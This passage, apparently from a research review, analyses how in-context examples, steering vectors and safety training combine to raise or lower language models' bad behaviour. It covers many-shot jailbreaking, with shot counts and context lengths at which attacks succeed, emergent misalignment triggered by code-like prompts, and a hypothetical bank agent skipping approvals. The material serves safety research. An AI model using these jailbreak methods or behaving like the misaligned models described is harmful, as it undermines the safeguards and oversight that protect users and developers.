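It is also unclear what counts as an example. The examples in the persona contexts all pointed towards the persona and had the same format as the test question. The bank's agent has a messier history, with perhaps three skipped approvals among hundreds of correct ones, some of them shortened to a line in a summary. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the results of coin tosses in different formats and measured how readily new tosses changed their estimates. An ideal reasoner would give 64 past tosses the same weight in any format. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when they were listed one by one, depending on the model and on how the question was asked, and 9 to 151 when they were summarised as totals. For an agent that compresses its history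 as it works, there may be no single number to use for N.

The Bayesian interpretation is less well supported than the equation. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar curve to Llama-3.1-8B as it learned to continue sequences of words produced by walking around a hidden grid or ring. The evidence pointed to two parallel mechanisms, one that infers the overall structure and one that copies transitions from earlier in the sequence. A good fit to the curve therefore doesn't show that the model is weighing hypotheses. The equation may predict well for some other reason, which would make it riskier to extend to contexts unlike those in the experiment.

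### Tests with free text and newer models

Most harm from a deployed model would come through longer text or actions, not yes-or-no answers. The steering half of the equation describes longer text fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified network in which steering adds a fixed amount per unit of strength to each word's score, much like the a·m term. They then steered eleven language models, sampled 32 free-text replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength, and had another model judge whether the trait was present. The share of replies with the trait mostly followed a sigmoid as strength increased. The exceptions included cases where the steered model produced strings of punctuation. The study did not vary the number of examples, so it can't show whether the effects of context and steering add in free text.

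The context half is harder to carry over. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate their emotions after each sentence. Steering changed how the ratings developed over a story, but it also affected related concepts, so steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger. They note that the build-up of evidence is difficult to model directly in such text because it varies enormously with what the text says. One sentence can undo the effect of the previous ten, which no smooth function of length would capture.

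Results from newer models also cast doubt on the claim that steering adds a constant. The derivation assumes that the concept's direction keeps its meaning as the context grows. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed a role play in which an assistant discusses chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, false answers to questions about that topic lay further in the "true" direction than true answers did, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they had been. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. If so, the vector v does not drop out of the derivation, and the effect of steering depends on what the model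 has read.

The coin-toss study by Li and colleagues directly tested whether context and steering add. They steered models towards heads or tails, showed them new tosses, and measured how far the steering shifted the log-odds as the tosses accumulated. In Llama-3.1-8B the shift stayed constant, as the additive equation requires. This is useful independent support, but it comes from the model on which the equation already had its main success.

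In Qwen3-8B, steering had no visible effect at first, then shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 once new tosses arrived. It also made the model far less responsive to the tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of tosses. In both models, the effects of steering and context interact even in log-odds, so an equation fitted to short contexts would underestimate the effect of steering in long ones. Coin tosses are very different from psychopathy or skipped approvals, so these results may not apply there. Qwen3.8-27B also has an unusual design, in which most layers carry forward a running state instead of attending to the whole text. It is therefore unclear whether size, generation or design explains the difference between the two models.

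The constant shift in Llama-3.1-8B also depended on keeping the vector in place while the model read the new tosses, as in the persona experiments. When Li and colleagues instead added the vector once, at the end of the earlier tosses, sixteen new tosses removed at least 88% of its effect in Llama-3.1-8B and at least 76% in Qwen3-8B. A neutral passage of the same length removed none of it. In Qwen3.8-27B, between 34% and 61% of the vector's effect remained after the sixteen tosses, compared with 29% of the effect of real earlier tosses.

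## When do stronger interventions stop having more effect?

If effects add in log-odds, each further unit of steering raises the log-odds by the same amount, but this stops being true at large strengths. If a developer keeps increasing a pressure and the rate of bad behaviour levels off, the model has not necessarily reached its worst. The rate may have reached its 100% ceiling, the log-odds may have stopped rising, or the model may be too damaged to give a valid answer. A second pressure would have a different effect in each case.

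### Three causes of a flat curve

When the measured rate or score for a behaviour is already near its maximum, the underlying disposition can grow much stronger without any visible effect. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered a model towards ten personality traits, and another model scored the replies from 0 to 100. The score for dependability was 93.5 without steering, 93.7 at a strength of 1 and 92.7 at a strength of 2. The score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8 and then 96.2 at the same strengths. Dependability had little room to rise, though steering the other way lowered it to 68.9. A ceiling can hide how strong an opposing intervention would need to be. A safety instruction strong enough to bring a 99% rate of bad behaviour down to 50% would bring a 99.99% rate down only to 99%.

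An intervention's effect can be small without levelling off. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 12.6 and then 20.8, and Feng and colleagues attribute the small increase to safety training. If we treat these scores as rates, which is a rough approximation, each unit of strength added 0.5 to 0.6 to the log-odds, with no sign of levelling off.

Log-odds can also stop changing as steering gets stronger. Language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so adding a very large steering vector shrinks everything else to almost nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as the strength grows without limit, the scores for the next word come to depend only on the vector, not on the prompt. The log-odds between any two words therefore approach a constant that adding examples to the context can't change. So even if the effects of context and steering add at moderate strengths,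 they must interact at extreme ones.

Incoherence can look like a weaker disposition. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), researchers tried to remove a concept from models' replies by subtracting a steering vector at strengths up to twice the size of the activations. At the highest strength, every model had lost most of the concept but also nearly all of its fluency. They therefore counted only the effect at strengths that preserved at least 80% of a model's normal fluency. Within that limit, subtracting a single ordinary difference-of-means vector removed 24% to 46% of the concept.

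### Weight updates and steering as changes to activations

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to separate these effects and to put weight changes and steering on the same footing. A linear layer of a network turns its input activations h into Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a list of numbers added to the result. With an intervention, the output becomes

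(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

so the output activations change by m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb. Here ΔW and Δb are the changes to the weights and the bias, and m₁ and m₂ are their strengths.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes both W and b. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, keeps W fixed and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, so ΔW = BA. Steering changes only b. An experimenter can multiply any of these changes by a strength m and compare the resulting curves. The size of a weight update's effect still varies with the input, because ΔW is multiplied by h, whereas steering adds the same vector for every input.

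A fixed vector can therefore only approximate a weight update. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derived steering vectors from LoRA updates and proved an upper bound on the error that grows with the square of the strength. The paper trained updates for three harmless styles (laboured analogies, bullet points and archaic language) and tested all eight on-off combinations in three models. When the weight updates were added together, the replies showed a requested style 78.2% of the time on average. With vectors derived from the same updates, the average was 42.6%. The vectors acted at one layer and the merged weights at every layer, which may explain much of the gap. These averages also mix single styles with combinations, so they don't show how much less often each style appeared when it was combined with others.

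### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues paired each question with two matched answers, A₊, which expresses a concept, and A₋, which expresses its opposite. Preference is the model's leaning between the two. Utility is its ability to give a valid answer of either kind, which they measure as U = P(A₊) + P(A₋). On the log-odds scale,

preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [U / (1 − U)].

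Suppose a model gives the bad answer with probability 18% and the good one with probability 2%. Its utility is the sum, 20%, and 90% of its valid answers are bad. A stronger intervention reduces the two probabilities to 1.98% and 0.02%. The rate of bad answers has fallen by a factor of about nine, but the bad share of valid answers has risen to 99%, and the preference log-odds have risen from 2.2 to 4.6. Someone who counted only bad answers would think the intervention had backfired.

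This separation assumes that an intervention damages the model's ability to give A₊ and its ability to give A₋ equally. It also works best when these are the only two valid answers. In free text, a model could write a good reply that matches neither, so a low U doesn't necessarily mean the reply is incoherent.

### The linear, transitional and convergence regions

Xu and colleagues intervened at one layer each of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used three sets of tasks: classification questions about psychopathy, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. For each, they made two weight updates, two LoRA updates and three steering vectors, then varied their strength in both directions.

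The curves had similar shapes for all three forms of intervention. Preference log-odds rose in nearly a straight line at small strengths (the linear region), then bent (the transitional region) and levelled off (the convergence region). Utility was usually highest near zero strength and fell as strength increased in either direction, before it also levelled off. In some cases, a weak intervention improved utility.

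Xu and colleagues explain this with the idea of an activation manifold, a small part of the space of possible activations where those produced by ordinary inputs lie. Later layers have learned to read activations from that region. A small push changes the model's preference and leaves the activations readable, but a large one carries them to places where later layers read them badly. The loss enters as a validity factor between 0 and 1,

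D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−q),

where m₀ is the strength at which the activations are closest to the manifold, L sets how far they can move before the loss matters, and q sets how steeply validity then falls. The two curves are

preference log-odds = (gm + r)·D(m) + c

utility log-odds = u·D(m) + c′.

Here g is the preference gained per unit of strength, r and u are what the original activations contribute, and c and c′ are constants. Each curve has its own fitted D. The term gm appears only in the preference equation because the steering direction is roughly perpendicular to the utility direction, so utility changes only as validity falls. While D stays near 1, preference rises in a straight line, as in the additive equation for context and steering.

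At large strengths, the term gm·D(m) scales as m^(1−2q), so it levels off above its starting point only if q is exactly ½. If q is larger, preference peaks and then falls back towards c. Over the limited range of an experiment, a slow decline can be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

The equations fit well. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was at least 0.95 in 36 of 42 preference fits, with a low of 0.83, and at least 0.96 in every utility fit. On separate test questions, most fits were again above 0.95, but one was only 0.70. These results are good evidence for the shape of the curves, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, because D has separate values for positive and negative strengths, and the researchers refitted it to the test questions instead of using the original fit to predict the results. They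 also used the curve to infer the distance from the manifold instead of measuring it.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides some independent support. On simple questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering in a straight line produced patterns of answers far from any that the model gives naturally. Steering along a curved path fitted to the model's activations kept the answers close to natural ones. However, a disposition such as power seeking may lack the unusually tidy structure of the days of the week.

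Strengthening a weight update in these experiments is also different from training for longer. Xu and colleagues multiplied a finished update, whereas further training keeps adjusting the weights to reproduce the training text, which is normally fluent. A model trained for five times as long may therefore stay coherent even if multiplying its original update by five would make it incoherent. The experiments don't show how many training steps it takes to reach the convergence region.

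Xu and colleagues also tested interventions only one at a time, although their equation allows for two strengths, m₁ and m₂. The shared shape makes it plausible that weight updates and steering use up the same limited room on the manifold, but showing this would require testing both at once.

### Several steering vectors at once

Experiments that combine steering vectors come closer to such a test. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone, and applied up to four at once to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first tuned each vector alone to express its style as strongly as possible while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. Then they combined pairs in several ways.

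| Method for two vectors | Qwen: fall in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: fall in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

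The falls are in points on a 100-point scale, relative to each style's score when steered alone. Only averaging vectors of equal length at layer 20 kept both models coherent with a moderate loss of expression, although one style often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods left the styles unexpressed or even reversed them. Equal-length averaging at layer 20 still gave Qwen the best balance, while averaging at tuned strengths seemed best for Llama.

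The losses have at least two causes. Averaging two vectors gives each half its weight, and averaging four gives each a quarter, so expression falls partly because each vector is applied more weakly. This would also explain why coherence rose as more vectors of equal length went into the average. Adding vectors at different layers keeps each at its full tuned strength, but in that case the fall in expression came with badly damaged text. The study therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much one vector weakens another.

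How well two vectors combine seems to depend heavily on their strength. When Feng and colleagues added two nearly perpendicular vectors at moderate strength, the traits scored 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as the 88.4 and 45.6 they had scored alone. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at the highest strength in the study's range. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40. Those 40 were all among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default. Most of the traits that worry safety researchers are of this kind, so steering strongly towards two different bad traits could leave both scores low. The study classified pairs by trait scores alone, so the results don't show whether the traits interfered with each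 other or the text became incoherent.

The angle between the vectors also matters. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) applied each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, in four models with 8 to 70 billion weights. A vector for the language of the reply combined well with a nearly perpendicular vector that weakened refusals, and the pair did better than written instructions. The language vector overlapped slightly more with a vector for brevity, and that pair did worse than instructions on average. Separate layers worked better here than they did for Subbiah and colleagues. This may be because the language vector acted much earlier in the network than the others, whereas Subbiah and colleagues used only layers 16 and 20, or neighbouring layers when two styles shared a layer.

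### Two pressures beyond the linear region

Xu and colleagues' equations show how two interventions that look harmless separately could combine. Suppose that several interventions each move a model's activations by 3 units in the same direction, and that the equations hold for the total movement, m. In this invented example, D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/100), preference is m·D(m) − 4 and utility is 8·D(m) − 4, both in log-odds.

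| Doses | Preference if effects added | Preference from the equation | Bad share of valid answers | Valid answers | Bad answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 98% | 1.8% |
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 22% | 97% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 87% | 52% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 73% | 60% | 44% |
| 4 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 71% | 33% | 23% |

One dose has 92% of the effect that a linear relationship would predict, so someone who tested each intervention alone would conclude that it was in the linear region. The combined effect of two doses is 1.1 log-odds smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Four doses produce bad answers about as often as one does, though for a very different reason. The overall rate of bad answers is highest at two doses, so a developer who tested only the smallest and largest numbers of doses would miss the peak.

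Interventions at right angles would interfere less. Two perpendicular pushes of 3 units move the activations only 4.2 units in total, so if validity depends on that distance, D falls to 0.85 instead of 0.74. But pressures that bring out the same bad behaviour may well share a direction, and combinations of those pressures matter most for safety.

None of these experiments shows how context affects the point at which stronger interventions stop having more effect. Examples in the context change activations through the model's ordinary processing, so they probably don't push activations off the manifold the way an added vector can. A long context could still reduce the effect of steering or a weight update if it had already moved the activations in the same direction.

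Incoherence could also mislead the bank. Suppose that under one pressure its agent completes 95% of its runs and skips the approval in 20% of those, or 19% of all runs. Under two pressures it completes 20% and skips the approval in 60% of those, or 12% of all runs. The bank would see an improvement even though the disposition had become much worse, and a small repair that made the agent coherent again could expose the worse disposition. Better-made interventions can do the same. Xu and colleagues designed a training method that protects utility. For weight updates in Qwen, it raised the AxBench concept score from 1.54 to 1.70 out of 2, and a combined score that also covers fluency and instruction following from 1.13 to 1.43.

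Looking only at coherent answers helps, but the result depends on the cut-off. Subbiah and colleagues note that alignment researchers generally use a coherence score of 50, but they chose 75 to exclude repetitive text. With any cut-off, if an intervention garbles the replies it affects most, the coherent ones that remain will make the model's disposition look better than it is.

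## Does safety training change where context starts or how fast it works?

Safety training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that makes unwanted behaviour less likely, so it works against a context full of bad examples. Developers can use a trained model's behaviour on short prompts to predict its behaviour after a hundred bad examples only if they know whether the training changed the initial rate of bad behaviour or how fast that rate rises as examples are added.

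Bigelow and colleagues fitted an equation in which the log-odds of bad behaviour after N examples, without steering, are b + γN^(1−α). Training that only lowers b reduces the log-odds by the same amount at every N, so the effects of training and context add. Training that changes γ or α interacts with context, because its effect depends on N. For example, an invented model with b = −2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 needs four examples to reach an even chance of behaving badly. Lowering b to −6 raises that number to 36, and so does cutting γ to a third.

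| Examples | Before training | After an offset (b = −6) | After a change of slope (γ = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 1.8% | 20.9% |
| 16 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 33.9% |
| 36 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 79.1% |

Both trained models have an elicitation distance of 36 examples when the threshold is an even chance. The model with the offset looks far better on short prompts, because a gentler slope makes no difference when there are no examples. After 100 examples, the model with the gentler slope is better.

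### The case for a fixed offset

There is a theoretical reason to expect an offset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer rewards replies that people prefer and penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour. Let π₀(y|x) be the original model's probability of giving reply y to input x, π(y|x) the trained model's probability, and r(x,y) the reward. For each input, training tries to maximise

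Σ π(y|x)·r(x,y) − β·Σ π(y|x)·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible replies. The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved, and β sets how much each unit of movement costs. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, so the derivative must be the same for every reply:

r(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − β = constant.

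Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the result for a bad reply by the result for a good one removes Z(x), and taking logarithms leaves

trained log-odds = original log-odds + [r(x,bad) − r(x,good)]/β.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, extend this to whole classes of replies. If every reply of one kind earns at least Δ more than every reply of the other kind, ideal training multiplies the odds in favour of the first kind by at least e^(Δ/β). (They write β for the inverse of the β used here.)

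If the bad reply's reward is 2 lower than the good one's and β is 0.5, the log-odds of the bad reply fall by 4, which is the offset in the table. Halving β would double the offset and raise the number of examples needed from 36 to 100.

But the input x includes the whole context, so the offset is constant only if the difference in reward doesn't change with context. A grader that looks only at the last reply might penalise a harmful answer equally after no examples and after a hundred, while one that reads the whole conversation might penalise it less after a hundred because it treats the answer as part of a game.

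The formula also describes a model that has trained on every input and can adjust its replies to each one separately, so it doesn't determine how a model trained only on short prompts will respond to a prompt containing a hundred examples. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce chosen replies, has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Dierking and colleagues point out that its ideal result gives the chosen reply a probability of one, which would be an infinite offset. Developers stop training long before that, and the size of the effect depends on when they stop.

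### Why a long enough prompt can overcome an offset

A finite offset delays bad behaviour but doesn't rule it out if the log-odds keep rising with the number of examples. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

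P = w·P_bad + (1 − w)·P_good.

The weight w may be tiny, but each sentence of a prompt in the style of the bad source is more probable under P_bad than under P_good, by an average of at least d in log-probability. After n sentences, the log-odds of the bad source are therefore roughly log[w/(1 − w)] + dn, and the two sources become equally likely after about log(1/w)/d sentences. With d = 5, that is 2.8 sentences if w is one in a million and 4.1 if w is one in a billion. Training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer thus lengthens the required prompt by little more than one sentence.

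The theorem assumes that w is above zero, that P_bad keeps behaving badly after any prompt, and that the gap between the sources stays above d however long the prompt is. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds if the gap shrinks gradually, following a power law. But if each further sentence added half as much evidence as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first contribution, and a low enough w would be safe against prompts of this kind at any length. A model's context window may also be too short for the prompt the theorem requires.

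Experiments by Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility that safety training makes context work faster. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for P_bad, and fed its sentences to the ordinary chat model. After about three sentences, the chat model's predictions came close to the stand-in's. For the version without safety training, the estimated d was a fifth as large. Safety training may have lowered w while raising d, so that the model started further from bad behaviour but moved towards it faster. They rightly leave this as a conjecture, because the stand-in was a separate model, not a component of the one they tested.

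### The power law of 2024

The best-known measurements of the slope come from Claude 2.0 and other models that developers have since replaced. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled models' contexts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Claude 2.0 resisted five such shots, but 256 worked consistently. The average loss of a harmful reply, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability, followed a power law:

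−log P = C·n^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast the loss falls, and K is a floor that the loss approaches. (This α is not the one in the equation for personas.) If K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C as its intercept and α as its slope.

Anil and colleagues refitted the law at successive stages of training. Supervised and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, making harmful replies less likely at a given number of shots, but neither reduced the exponent α. They then trained against the attack directly, using prompts of up to ten shots. Supervised training on harmless replies to these prompts gave the same pattern in tests of up to 30 shots, and so did reinforcement learning on a smaller relative of Claude 2.0. They concluded that this kind of training delays the failure but does not prevent it,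 and warned that combining many shots with another jailbreak could undo some of the delay.

The delay can still be long. Suppose α = 0.5 and K = 0. The loss then reaches 1, which corresponds to a probability of 37%, when C/√n = 1, so n = C². If training doubles C, the number of shots needed quadruples, for example from 64 to 256 when C rises from 8 to 16.

It is tempting to read a change in the intercept alone as proof that training and context add, but on the log-odds scale they don't. Doubling C doubles the loss at every number of shots, and the resulting shift in log-odds depends on how large the loss was:

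| Shots | Probability, C = 8 | Probability, C = 16 | Change in log-odds from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | −4.0 |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | −2.1 |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | −1.3 |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | −1.0 |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | −0.8 |

Under the additive equation, training that lowers the log-odds by 4 after four shots would still lower them by 4 after 1,024, whereas under the power law most of that protection would be gone by then. The effects also add under the power law, but on the scale of the logarithm of the loss. "Training moves only the starting point" therefore describes a fixed offset in log loss in the 2024 results, but a fixed offset in log-odds in the additive equation.

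The two laws also describe different outcomes. Anil and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives a particular harmful reply, word for word, which is much lower than the probability that it gives some harmful reply. The additive equation describes the choice between two short answers. A model could follow both laws, but a developer can't combine the effect of training from one with the effect of context from the other.

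### Priors and what the model learns from examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, proposed a curve whose parameters separate the two possible effects of training. The model acts as if it were working out which of several tasks the examples come from. With two tasks, the log-odds of the bad one after n examples are

log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + E·n·log(P⁺/P⁻).

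The prior probabilities of the bad task and the alternative are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that each task gives to a bad example, and E is how efficiently the model learns from each example. Training that changes only the priors shifts the log-odds of the bad task by a constant. Training that changes E, P⁺ or P⁻ changes the slope, which is how much each example moves the log-odds. The chance of a bad answer is a weighted average of P⁺ and P⁻, so P⁺ also limits how high that chance can go.

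For instance, let the prior odds be one to a thousand, with P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.3 and E = 1. The bad task becomes the more likely one after about 6 examples. Training that cuts the prior odds to one to a million raises this number to about 13, but enough examples still bring the rate of bad answers close to 90%. A developer would much prefer training that lowers P⁺ to 0.4 instead, because it raises the number to 24 and keeps the rate below 40% however many examples follow.

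To see which parameters training changes, Arora and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on sequences from five simple random processes, in equal shares. They then fine-tuned the models on one process and used examples in the context to bring back the other four. Light fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but hardly affected what the models had learned about each process. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the models gave to correct continuations of the unwanted processes. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors changed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, disrupted more of what the models had learned, including about the process it was meant to favour.

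Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Instruct, the version Meta had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Instruct had lower priors for harmful replies and for three undesirable personality traits. With enough examples, though, the fitted probability that the bad task was the right one approached 1 for both versions. They take this as evidence that real instruction training changes only the priors, perhaps because it uses far less computation than the original training.

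This reading is reasonable, but it depends on the choice of curve. Across seven instruction-trained models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most comparisons between the laws were not statistically significant. If several curves fit about equally well, the effect of the same training can appear as an offset in one and a change of slope in another, as in the power law example.

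### Training on long prompts

Training can slow the rate at which added shots change a model's behavior. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended with a refusal or a polite answer. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 Turbo judged inappropriate when the shots showed an assistant insulting its user, with 100 test prompts in each cell.

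| Shots | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 42% | 2% |
| 48 | 97% | 3% |

Going from no shots to 48 raised the log-odds of an inappropriate reply by 7.4 before fine-tuning and had no measurable effect afterwards. Without any shots, the two versions behaved almost identically, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have concluded that the training did nothing. A hundred prompts can't distinguish 2% from 3%, but sampling error could not plausibly explain this result if training had only shifted the log-odds by a fixed amount. The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples, and did as well as before on a task it could only work out from the shots.

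Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to their training prompts, which presented the invented conversations in several formats. Length may also matter, because Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful or 65 insulting shots and tested on up to 48. Their flat curve therefore covers only the range the model had trained on. For one set of harmful questions, the loss after fine-tuning still fell slowly as shots were added, and they projected that jailbreaks would return at around 256 shots.

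In a side experiment, they also trained the model to predict the bad replies inside the invented conversations. This flattened the curves very effectively, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to behave badly. The theorem about mixtures suggests why it could work. If a well-behaved model predicts that users will paste in bad conversations, such a conversation is only weak evidence of a badly behaved model, so d falls.

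### What newer models show

Newer models differ greatly in how they respond to many-shot prompts. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four models up to 128 examples of an assistant complying with requests, some harmful and some benign. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of harmful requests without examples, and its rate stayed low throughout. Google's Gemma 4 31B started at 22.4% and rose by 34 to 42 percentage points with 64 examples, depending on how many of them were harmful. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to resist many-shot prompts, but the flat curve can't confirm this without an earlier version of the model for comparison.

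Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B that its developers had released from successive stages of training. They modelled the log-odds of complying with a harmful request as a function of the numbers of harmful and benign examples in the prompt. After supervised training, benign examples made harmful compliance more likely. According to the fitted equation, 63 of them would multiply the odds by about 1.5. This effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation and did not return after a final round of reinforcement learning. Training and context therefore interacted in log-odds in this large, recent model, but the result doesn't show whether harmful examples also lost some of their effect.

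*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured jailbreak success rates from 32 to 256 shots. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose with the number of shots but reached only 10.7% and 12.1%. The paper also compared two kinds of safety training for long conversations. At 32 shots, one lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 63.5% to 28.0% and the other lowered it to 25.0%, reductions of 1.5 and 1.7 in log-odds. A comparison at a single number of shots can't show whether training lowered the log-odds equally at every number of shots or made them rise more slowly as shots were added.

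Chen and colleagues suggest that a model processing harmful examples behaves as if it were being briefly fine-tuned on them. In two small models, the activations for a fixed harmful request drifted steadily towards those for harmless requests as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. If context and training both move activations in this way, their effects should add while the movements are small. But the derivation doesn't explain the drift, because it averages the update over all the examples. The predicted movement therefore grows with the number of examples only if the assumed step size grows too.

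Counting shots is a questionable way to measure context. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), attack success depended mainly on context length and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens, whether the context held many short examples or fewer long ones. A slope measured against shots may therefore partly reflect safety training failing at lengths it never covered. Dai and Patel also changed the compliance rate of Gemma 4 31B by 35 percentage points just by reordering the same 64 examples.

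A plain instruction in the context can also pull a model away from its training. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism, then told them to answer from the other side. The models preferred the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, instructions to take the other side worked less and less often. Near the end of training, Llama 3.1 almost never followed them in multiple-choice questions and could no longer identify the answer that matched the other side.

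A fixed offset could produce this apparent interaction. Suppose an instruction always adds 6 to the log-odds of the other side's answer. The instruction succeeds if training has lowered those log-odds to −4 but fails if training has lowered them to −10, even though it adds the same amount in both cases. Weakening the penalty for departing from the original model also made instructions fail more often, as the offset formula predicts. Dierking and colleagues counted only which answer was more probable, so their results can't distinguish a fixed offset from an interaction.

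Another experiment favours a change of slope. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3.1 to recognise which answer matched each side. The model then followed instructions on more than 90% of new questions, but mostly kept its trained preference when given none. A fixed offset could explain this only if the brief training had made the preference much weaker without reversing it. The probabilities behind each answer, which the researchers had to compute anyway, would show whether this happened.

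## What happens when a fine-tuned model meets a context like its training data?

The safety training described so far changed how strongly models responded to bad examples in the context. Fine-tuning on bad data can also make a model respond to cues that had no visible effect on it before, such as a request to format the answer as code. *Conditional misalignment* provides the best evidence of this, which is also the strongest evidence that the effects of training and context don't simply add.

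The experiments start from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when models trained on insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers already depended on the prompt, rising from 20% to 65% for GPT-4o when the questions evoked coding.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

Developers sometimes dilute bad training data with good data to try to prevent emergent misalignment. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes of the insecure code and helpful, harmless chat replies, varying the share of code. They asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 100 answers to each from at least three separately trained models per mix. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers left out those that were incoherent or consisted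 of code. They asked the questions with no system prompt and again with one that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the code-like format, GPT-4o fine-tuned on a 20% mix already shows most of the misalignment it shows after a 90% mix. On the standard questions alone, dilution would seem to work.

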